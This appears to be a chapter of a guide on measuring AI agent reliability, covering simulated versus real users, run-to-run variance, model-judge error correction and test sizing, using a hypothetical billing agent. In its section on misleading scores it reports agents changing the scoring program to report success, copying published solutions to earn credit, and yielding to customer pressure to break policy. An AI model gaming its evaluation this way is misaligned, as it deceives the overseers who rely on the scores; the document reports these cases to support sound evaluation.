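*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a way to check whether a simulated user of a coding agent adapts. The researchers replayed each recorded session with one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. A simulated user that only followed the recording would have little reason to prefer the second agent. The company could run the same check on its billing agent. It could tell one version to ask for the account number twice and see whether the simulated customer complains.

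## How results change with real requests and real users

Test requests are often clearer than the ones people actually send, and simulated customers can be easier to deal with than real ones. Experiments published in 2026 measured how much these differences change the results.

### Requests that leave things out

Many benchmarks for coding agents take their tasks from GitHub, where developers describe faults in detail so that other people can fix them. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 problem statements from two of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents. The requests came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions with coding agents. The researchers took the first message of each session and discarded those that did not ask for programming work.

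A language model sorted the content of each request into categories. For bug reports, these were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem, the user's software set-up, and additional details such as links and dates. For feature requests, they were the feature, the reason for wanting it, and additional details. Users gave only the problem or feature, with or without additional details, in 88% of the real requests, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements.

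The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and ran seven models three times on each version. Every model solved fewer of the rewritten tasks, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Success rates fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes but only 3.7 points on new features.

When the researchers made the wording more casual but kept all the information, no model's success rate changed significantly. They then removed the information step by step for four of the models.

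| Information removed | Average change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Bug: additional details, software set-up and steps to reproduce | −1.8 points |
| Bug: the behaviour the user wants | −8.0 points |
| Feature: the reason for wanting it | −3.4 points |

Removing the desired behaviour caused a significant loss for all four models. Removing the reason for a feature had a less certain effect, because three of the four lost less than 3 points.

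A developer who reports that a program crashes on an empty file may want it to show a warning, skip the file or create a new one. The agent could not ask during the test, so it had to guess. The benchmark's checks were written for one solution, so some of the extra failures may be reasonable guesses that a real user would have accepted or quickly corrected.

The 6.4 points may also overstate the drop for an average benchmark task, because Kim and colleagues used only the 403 of 1,229 tasks that contained every kind of information they wanted to remove. The other tasks had less information to remove. They also did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what a user wants.

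Rewriting the tasks moved MiMo V2.5 Pro from fourth place to second, but it finished only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus. The paper reports a significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, although the success rates it lists give a shift of only 1.5 points. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence for choosing MiMo over Qwen.

The same problem can affect a test of the billing agent. Suppose customers say what result they want in 20% of real disputes, and the agent fails on 4% of those and 9% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 8%. If a tester writes the requests and says what result is wanted in 90% of them, the measured rate will be 4.5%. The experiment with coding requests shows that such an error is possible, but the company has to measure how large the error is on its own disputes.

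### Simulated customers compared with people

τ-bench normally uses a language model to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave that role to 451 people instead. Three people attempted each of the 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

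The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A company that relied on that simulator would have expected a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, or about six failures for every ten that occurred with people.

People gave the agent less help than GPT-4o did when it simulated the user. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% used polite words, compared with 49%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person sent little more than a name and postcode when the agent asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences and finished in three. People also accused the agent of bad service more often than simulators did. The study did not isolate which of the simulators' habits raised the success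 rate.

Four simulators trained specifically to imitate people erred in the opposite direction, producing lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes behaved like the customer-service agent.

The researchers combined their comparisons into a User-Sim Index:

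USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + R + 100(1 − G)) / 6

The four D scores measure how closely a simulator matches people in how it communicates, what information it gives, how it handles uncertainty and questions, and how it reacts to errors. R measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. G is the average gap, across five levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people.

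Each D score averages several habits. If a habit appears in M% of the simulator's messages and H% of people's, its score is

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7.

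A simulator with a high index can still give a poor estimate of the agent's failure rate. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth of the 31 simulators, but its average gap in success rates was 17.2 points. The gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked 28th, was 8.1 points, the same as the gap between groups of people. A buyer who wants to estimate failures should therefore check the gap separately, as the researchers recommend.

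Better instructions may not be enough to close the gap. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and object to mistakes. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but its gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29 and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers can both overstate and understate an agent's success. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each possible level of success, from none of five runs to all five. The agent's average success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design. When participants in the United States played the customer, it was 45.2%.

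The difference is small overall but larger for some groups of tasks. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

A selection effect may explain part of the first result, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to choose the tasks and to represent the simulated results. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. The agent may therefore have failed all five runs of some tasks by chance, and new simulated runs might have produced some successes too.

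They also compared groups of users. Each participant attempted four of the 18 tasks, and most groups had about 40 participants.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| US, White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
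| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two US groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant.

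An operational profile may therefore need to group users by more than the job roles in Musa's method. A simulator that gives the right average for one group can give the wrong one for another. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulated customer to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and of African American Vernacular English speakers, but further from those of the other two groups.

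An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A vendor could therefore raise its agent's score by almost nine percentage points by choosing a different simulator.

The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. A company should still count failures caused by a customer's mistake, because its real customers will also misread questions and forget details, and part of the agent's job is to cope with that.

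Participants in both studies were paid to pretend to be customers. Someone who is owed money may be more persistent or more impatient than a participant with an invented order. Each study also tested only one agent with people. The studies show that simulated results can be wrong, but a buyer cannot use the 14-point gap in one or the 5-point gap in the other to correct simulations in general.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad testing and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers each kind of work. For the billing agent, the company could have people and the simulator play the customer in the same 100 disputes. If the agent fails much more often with people, the company should not use the simulated failure rate to decide whether to accept the agent.

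### When users have to act on the answer

A medical trial found a much larger gap, though it tested older models that gave advice in a chat rather than acting as agents. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms, named the conditions that might be relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

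The researchers also gave the ten descriptions directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

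In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the participant left something important out of the first message, and only seven of those participants added more later. Participants also often left a model's correct suggestion out of their final answer, perhaps because they could not tell which suggestions were good. On average, a model mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were correct.

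Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to how people did on the same scenarios. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict the results with people.

The person using a model can affect results as much as the model does. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. The two trials also used different cases, so comparing them does not directly measure the effect of expertise.

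The billing agent avoids some of this loss because it can issue a refund itself, without relying on the customer to follow its advice. It still depends on the customer to explain the problem. If the company used the agent to advise its clerks, it would have to test the clerks and the agent together, because clerks might ignore correct recommendations.

### Benchmarks built from production work

Experiments that change the wording or the user keep the same tasks. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead took their tasks from work that people wanted an AI system to do.

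In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) used requests to K-Dense Web, a scientific research agent that their company sells. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and took the first message of each, word for word, with any attached files. Nine models attempted each request, without the special databases and scientific tools that K-Dense's customers have. Three language models then graded the results.

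For 40.1% of the 1,602 runs, a majority of the judges decided that the run would satisfy the scientist without follow-up. The strictest judge accepted 22.2% of runs and the most lenient accepted 48.9%. No human checked their decisions.

The random draw is a major strength, but Brueckner and colleagues removed 22 of the 200 sessions because at least one model had refused the request. This let them compare all nine models on the same 178 tasks, but it made the sample less like real use. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied a majority of the judges on 71% of those tasks. Its success rate on all 200 could have been anywhere from 63%, if it had failed all 22 removed tasks, to 74%, if it had completed them all.

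For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with seven companies, for about a month each, to choose parts of the companies' work that could stand alone as tasks and to agree on how to score them. The 94 tasks include screening CVs, choosing computer parts within a budget and writing investment reports. The researchers left the requests as vague as they originally were where they could, because clarifying them would have made the work easier.

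The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, a different agent product, so testing the model alone would not have shown a buyer what to expect. All the models are several releases old.

| | K-Bench | AlphaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Random sessions on one platform | Work chosen with seven companies |
| What the agent receives | A user's first message and files | A prepared task with its documents |
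| Weighting | Every session counts equally | Six fields of work count equally |
| Whose use the mix matches | K-Dense Web's first requests, except those that a model refused | No single buyer's |

Even a random sample of requests from one platform can mislead a buyer whose work differs from that of the platform's users. In K-Bench, 70% of the requests came with files. The success rate was 35.6% on those requests and 50.7% on the rest. A laboratory that always attaches files should therefore expect a success rate closer to 36% than to the overall rate of 40%, if its work is otherwise similar and it accepts the judges' standard.

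AlphaEval's overall score gives equal weight to human resources and procurement, although it has 11 human resources tasks and 23 procurement tasks. The system with the highest overall score got 35.91 in human resources and 83.35 in procurement. Cursor with the same model scored higher in both, at 38.91 and 88.09. Cursor would have been the better choice for a company that needed only those two kinds of work.

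Many AlphaEval tasks also allow partial credit, so a score of 64 does not mean that the companies would have accepted 64% of the work. The benchmark is more useful to buyers as a method for turning their own work into tests than as a prediction of how often an agent will fail.

All nine models scored lower on the longest quarter of K-Bench's requests than on the shortest. This need not contradict the finding that missing information makes coding tasks harder, because longer scientific requests often ask for more work, whereas Kim and colleagues removed information without changing the task. K-Bench can show which real requests are hard for an agent, but measuring how much a missing detail contributed requires a controlled comparison like theirs.

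### What users can put right

A test that stops after the agent's first attempt can understate how useful the agent is, because real users can answer its questions, point out mistakes or ask it to try again.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. *SWE-chat* describes users who leave decisions to the agent and users who change their goal during a session. A benchmark with one fixed request and one fixed answer can't represent either kind of user.

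A language model gave 87.5% of the sessions in SWE-chat a success rating of at least 50. The seven models in the RealSWE experiment solved only 30% to 46% of the rewritten tasks. The gap does not measure how much conversation helps, because the tasks, agents and scoring differed. Developers also tend to give an agent work they think it can do, and a session rated 50 may have left much of the job undone.

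In the same collection, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' final versions, according to the summary in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. This isn't a success rate either, since a developer may throw away code from a useful experiment, but it suggests that many successful sessions involved a lot of correction.

For the billing agent, suppose its first answer is right in 80% of disputes. Customers notice three quarters of the mistakes, and the agent puts right 80% of those after they complain. The final success rate is

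0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.92

A test that checks only the first answer would show a 20% failure rate, although only 8% of disputes end in failure. In 5% of disputes the customer never notices the mistake, and in another 3% the agent fails to correct it. The agent corrects its mistake in the other 12%, but this still takes up the customer's time.

As with repeated attempts, this helps only if someone can recognise a mistake and the agent can undo it. Participants in the medical trial could ask as many questions as they liked but still often left out correct suggestions. A billing customer will notice a missing refund but may not notice one that is $2 short.

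Some newer coding benchmarks therefore include the conversation. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), the agent gets a vague description of a program and can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user answers from a fixed list of hidden requirements, which stops it from inventing new ones. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user reveals its goal gradually and can inspect the agent's files and run commands. Both benchmarks can test whether an agent asks good questions and uses the answers, but a real user may be less clear or less patient than the simulated one.

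*SWE-Together* (2026) stays closer to real use by rebuilding 109 tasks from recorded conversations between developers and agents. But a recorded session can become a test only if it has a recoverable starting point, a clear goal and a checkable result. This probably excludes sessions in which the user never made the goal clear, and agents may fail most often in those.

The company can measure both effects by having people play customers through whole disputes and recording whether the first answer was right, how many corrections they made and how the dispute ended. The 2.5% acceptance limit applies to the final result. These people should know only what a real customer would know. If they have seen the correct answers, they will catch mistakes that customers would miss, and the agent will look more reliable than it is.

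## How to repeat runs and judge their outcomes

When a company tests an agent by having someone play a customer in a dispute, it sees only one outcome. The agent might handle the same dispute differently the next time, and whoever scores the outcome may get it wrong.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks among the likelier ones at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word, but its output can still vary between runs. Servers process many users' requests together in batches of varying size, which slightly changes how the calculations round, and a rounding difference can decide between two words that are almost equally probable.

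Once one word differs between two runs, the agent can take different steps in each. The billing agent might search for a payment by date in one run and by amount in another, find different records and reach different conclusions. Tools also add variation, for example when one responds slowly.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired each of three open models with each of two sets of agent software, and ran every pair ten times at each of two temperatures. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. A temperature of zero did not make the scores steadier, and it cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A company should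 therefore test its agent at the temperature it will use in service.

Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on its third. The researchers found the most variation in complex tasks that involved several applications, where an early choice can affect every later step.

### The chance that every attempt succeeds

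While pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on task t with probability p_t, and there are T tasks, then

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Tᵏ) / T

The average success rate does not determine this figure.

| How the agent succeeds | Average | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 33% |
| Always on half the tasks, 60% of the time on the rest | 80% | 54% |
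| Always on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% |

With an average of 80%, pass^5 can't be lower than 33% or higher than 80%.

To estimate pass^k for one task from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded, testers use

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Eight successes in ten runs give a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power instead gives 33%. Plugging the observed rate directly into the formula overestimates pass^k on average and underestimates pass@k.

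A company might prefer the agent that always fails on the same tasks to one that might fail on anything, because it can learn to recognise those tasks and send them to a clerk. For a job that repeats every month, pass^12 is the chance of a year without a failure. But if each billing customer makes only one request, the chance that the next request fails is 20% for all three agents. The company's 2.5% limit therefore applies to the average failure rate, and pass^k adds information about how the failures are spread.

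One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^5 would have been only 0.5%, so it must have solved some tasks dependably and others by luck. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gives similar results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 47 of 107 operations-research tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three.

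### Consistency, reworded requests and injected faults

Rabanser and colleagues turned this variation into a score. Their 15 models attempted each task five times. The tasks were the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web research, files and calculations. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, its consistency is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

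The overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also scores 1 if all five runs fail, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The researchers chose this to separate steadiness from ability, but the score means little to a buyer without the success rate. Five runs make erratic agents look slightly steadier than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has a true consistency of 0 but would score 0.2 on average.

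The researchers then repeated the tasks under changed conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a casual user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the test software renamed fields, changed date formats or made tool calls fail. The robustness score for each change is the success rate under that change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1.

All 15 models had low outcome consistency, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rewording a request hurt some models far more than others, especially on GAIA. Over the two years of releases, the combined reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA.

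Failing tools did little harm, but the test was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, the software itself then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have reached the agent as failures, so the result is weak evidence that an agent will cope when a company's account system goes down.

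The study used one set of agent software per benchmark, so the same models might behave differently in a commercial product. Its combined score also drops when an agent takes different routes or uses different amounts of computing from run to run. That variation matters to an auditor, but not to a customer who gets the right refund either way. Every task counts equally, however often it comes up in real use.

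High consistency is possible with a newer agent. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, five times each. It completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. Its average was 87.2% and its pass^5 was 84%, which gives a consistency of 0.97 by the formula above. These tasks took only about six rounds of actions each, so the runs had less opportunity to diverge than in a long dispute. With an agent this consistent, the company would learn more from new tasks than from repeating old ones. The dependence between repeated runs also affects how many tests the company needs.

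### Program checks, human reviewers and model judges

A scoring procedure can pass a run that failed (a false pass) or fail a run that succeeded (a false failure).

Program checks work best when the correct end state is known exactly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a program and a model judge with human reviewers on 120 computer tasks. The program agreed with the reviewers on 113 tasks, and the model judge agreed with them on 95. The program could read the exact contents of each application, while the judge had to rely on partial evidence such as screenshots, in which a near miss can look correct. But a program checks only what its author thought of, so it may reject a valid solution. It also can't easily check whether the agent explained a charge to the customer accurately.

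People can judge an explanation, but they are slower and make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that other people had marked as successful and rejected eight. In one rejected run, the agent had to find a product pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

Agreement between reviewers can also look better than it is. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled the errors in agents' runs and agreed on 86.8% of decisions. A model agreed with them on 88.0%. Most decisions were that a particular error was absent, so even careless reviewers would often have agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Kappa was only 0.47 between the two people and 0.54 between the model and the people.

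Model judges are cheap enough to use on every run, but some are far too strict and others far too lenient. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge flagged 77% of 207 cases as policy violations, while people found violations in 20%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) covers the opposite error, in which model judges miss defects in agents handling real transactions.

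For the billing agent, a program can compare the final balances and refunds with the correct ones, a model judge can read all the conversations, and people can review a random sample of them.

The company also has to decide how to score a partial success, such as a correct refund without the confirmation the agent promised. Before the test, it should list the essential parts of each kind of request, then fail any run that misses one, because partial credit can hide failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on the OSWorld tasks with partial credit, although it left 12.8% of its runs incomplete.

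### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If the company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the reported failure rate. Let m be the share of failures that the judge misses and f the share of successes that it wrongly fails. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge will on average report

r = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

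Suppose a judge misses 40% of failures, wrongly fails 1% of successes, and reports a failure rate of 5%. The true failure rate is then (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 6.8%. In 10,000 runs, about 678 would be failures, and the judge would catch 407 of them. It would also wrongly fail 93 of the 9,322 successes, for a total of 500 reported failures.

The same judge can also make an agent look worse than it is. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out when the agent's true failure rate is f / (m + f), here 2.4%. Below that rate, the judge reports too many failures. For an agent that truly fails on 1% of demands, it would report about 1.6%, and most of those reported failures would be false. Above that rate, it reports too few, so for the billing agent, which fails on 4.2%, it would report about 3.5%.

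To estimate m and f, people have to review runs that the judge has also scored. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 runs and marks 50 as failures, and its error rates are estimated from 100 known failures and 400 known successes. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 9.9% for the true failure rate. Ignoring the judge's mistakes would give an interval of about 3.8% to 6.5%, which doesn't include the corrected estimate of 6.8%. At this failure rate, people would have to review about 1,500 randomly chosen runs to find 100 failures.

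Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction becomes unreliable as 1 − m − f gets smaller, because any error in m or f then distorts the result more. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the correction gave intervals too wide to be of much use.

Taking m and f from a different agent is also risky. Fiedler found that 1 − m − f for the same judge was 0.18 on one model's answers to a set of biology questions and 0.53 on another's. When one comparison used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result confidently favoured the wrong one. These were exam questions, but *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about agents, whose runs differ in ways that can affect the judge's accuracy. The paper recommends having people audit a random sample of runs, although its full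 procedure was still untested with live judges.

Another method starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people find failures in 7% of a random sample of runs, and the judge reports 4% on that sample but 5% on all the runs. The sample was probably slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate rises from 7% towards 8%, depending on how much weight the judge's verdicts deserve. Fiedler found that a version of this method worked better with weak judges. Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased if the reviewed runs differ from the rest. The company can avoid this by drawing the reviewed runs at random from the test.

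### Scores that are too high or too low

Even an accurate judge can't make up for a badly designed test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators need to read the full record of what an agent received, did and submitted. They collected cases in which these logs showed that scores were misleading.

| Cause | Success rate | Example |
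|---|---|---|
| The answer is within reach | Too high | Coding agents found the repair in later versions of the code |
| The agent interferes with scoring | Too high | Agents changed the scoring program to report success |
| Tools are missing or faulty | Too low | Tool errors accounted for over half of failed tasks in some evaluations |
| The test cuts off slow agents | Too low | Small gains in speed produced large gains in accuracy |
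| Scoring is too strict | Too low | Narrow numerical margins understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17% |

Kirgis and colleagues then examined all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They found faults in 25, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions and database errors. When they removed these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average pass^5 of under 2% on the faulty tasks, meaning the agents almost never passed one in all five runs.

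But they had looked only for tasks that wrongly failed agents, using very low success rates to find them. This kind of search can raise the scores, but it will not find tasks that are too easy to pass. The reviewers also disagreed about which tasks were faulty. An earlier audit by a team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33.

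In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error by auditing 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks for shortcuts that had earned credit. A model judge had to identify what the test exposed, how the agent used it and how that affected the score.

On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 67% of the passing runs had earned misleading credit, mostly by finding the source paper and copying its solution. On AutoLab, the figure was 24 of 36 runs. It was at most 21.7% in every other set of runs, and five sets had no cases. The researchers had preselected suspicious runs from five of the benchmarks, so these percentages don't show how common shortcuts are in agent benchmarks generally. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, the judge found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of twelve honest runs, so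 it may have undercounted.

In five cases, the researchers could compare the score with and without a shortcut. The scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. The largest difference came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between the runs.

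Finding a published solution is a useful skill, but it won't help with a problem that has none. The billing agent could take a similar shortcut by copying the clerk's decision from the notes if the tester forgot to restore an account to its earlier state.

The company should therefore read a random sample of successful runs as well as the failures, because correcting only the failures can only lower the measured failure rate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts failures into four categories: genuine failures, checker mistakes, broken tasks and unclear cases. Suppose a test of 1,000 demands records 50 failures, of which 35 are genuine, eight are checker mistakes, four come from broken tasks and three are unclear. Without the broken tasks, the failure rate is between 35 and 38 out of 996, or 3.5% to 3.8%, not counting any failures the checker wrongly passed.

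A task counts as broken only if the test caused the problem. If the real account system has the same fault, customers will be affected too, and the run counts as a failure. The same rule applies to time limits. A five-minute limit creates false failures if the company would let the agent work for ten minutes in service, but it is realistic if customers hang up after five.

### Counting severe failures separately

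A failure rate treats a late reply and a wrongly closed account as equals. Rabanser and colleagues therefore graded violations of the rules by severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those runs)

An agent can still get a high score despite rare disasters. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its runs scores 0.99, and so does an agent with severe violations in 1%. The weights treat a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, but a wrongly handled closure cost the billing company 100 times as much as a failed routine question. The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could conceal such cases. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or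 refunding the wrong amount.

An agent with few ordinary failures can still have many severe ones. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

For each run, the company should record whether the agent delivered the required service and the worst thing it did. An agent that issues the correct refund but first reads out another customer's details has committed a severe failure. The company could then report "38 failures in 1,000 demands, three of them severe", and set a separate, much stricter limit for severe failures.

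Model judges need particularly close checking here. In *PROBE*, every alarm the judge raised about one critical policy was false. People should review every run that a judge marks as severe and a sample of the runs it clears, especially account closures, where a missed failure would do the most harm.

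## How many tests are needed and how to weight them

The billing company wants 95% confidence that its agent fails on fewer than 2.5% of demands. The number of tests it needs depends on how many failures it will tolerate, how it picks the requests, and how much new information each test adds. The calculations below assume that the company judges every run correctly. If it uses an imperfect judge, it also has to correct for the judge's errors.

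### Tests without a failure

If an agent's failure probability is θ, the chance that it succeeds in n independent tests is (1 − θ)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so if an agent passes all n tests and n is large, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n. Sixty tests with no failures support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 5%, and 300 support a claim of at most about 1%.

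The company needs 119 tests without a failure to conclude that an agent's failure rate is below its 2.5% limit. The billing agent, which fails on 4.2% of demands, would pass all of them about 0.6% of the time. But an agent that fails on 1% of demands would pass only 30% of the time, even though it meets the limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Allowing no failures keeps the consumer's risk low with few tests, but the producer's risk is 70% for the agent that fails on 1% of demands.

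### Allowing a few failures

The company can give good agents a better chance by running more tests and tolerating a few failures. If it allows up to c failures, it needs the smallest n for which an agent exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

C(n, 0) × 0.975ⁿ + C(n, 1) × 0.025 × 0.975ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, c) × 0.025ᶜ × 0.975ⁿ⁻ᶜ ≤ 0.05

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a 1% agent passes | Chance that the billing agent passes |
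|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 418 | 76% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 675 | 92% | under 0.1% |

If the company runs 418 tests and allows up to five failures, the good agent passes three times in four. Five failures in 418 tests is a rate of 1.2%, so an agent's measured failure rate must be no more than about half the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% meets the limit but would pass this test only 16% of the time. If the company wants to buy agents like that, it needs a much larger test.

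Choosing n so that a good agent has a fair chance of passing is a form of power analysis. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends power analysis for deciding how many items to test. It does not cover agent evaluations but says many of its practices apply to them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced draft US guidance that does cover agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise too far.

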